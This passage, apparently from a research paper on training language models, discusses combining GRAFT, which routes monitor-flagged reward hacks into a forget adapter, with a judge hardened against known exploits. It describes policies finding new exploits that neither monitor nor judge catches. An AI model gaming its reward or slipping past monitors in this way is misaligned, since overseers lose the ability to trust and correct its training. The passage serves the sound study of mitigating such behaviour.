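Combining GRAFT with a hardened judge is less straightforward. Retraining a judge on known exploits removes their reward, much as a penalty does, and Baldo and colleagues' policy then found new ones. GRAFT works partly because flagged hacks still earn reward, so the policy is under less pressure to find others. If the hardened judge rejects the same hacks that the monitor flags, the policy will stop producing them, the forget adapter will have little to learn, and the remaining hacks will be the ones that neither system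 catches. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. Similarly, a developer could harden the judge against some exploits and leave others to GRAFT.
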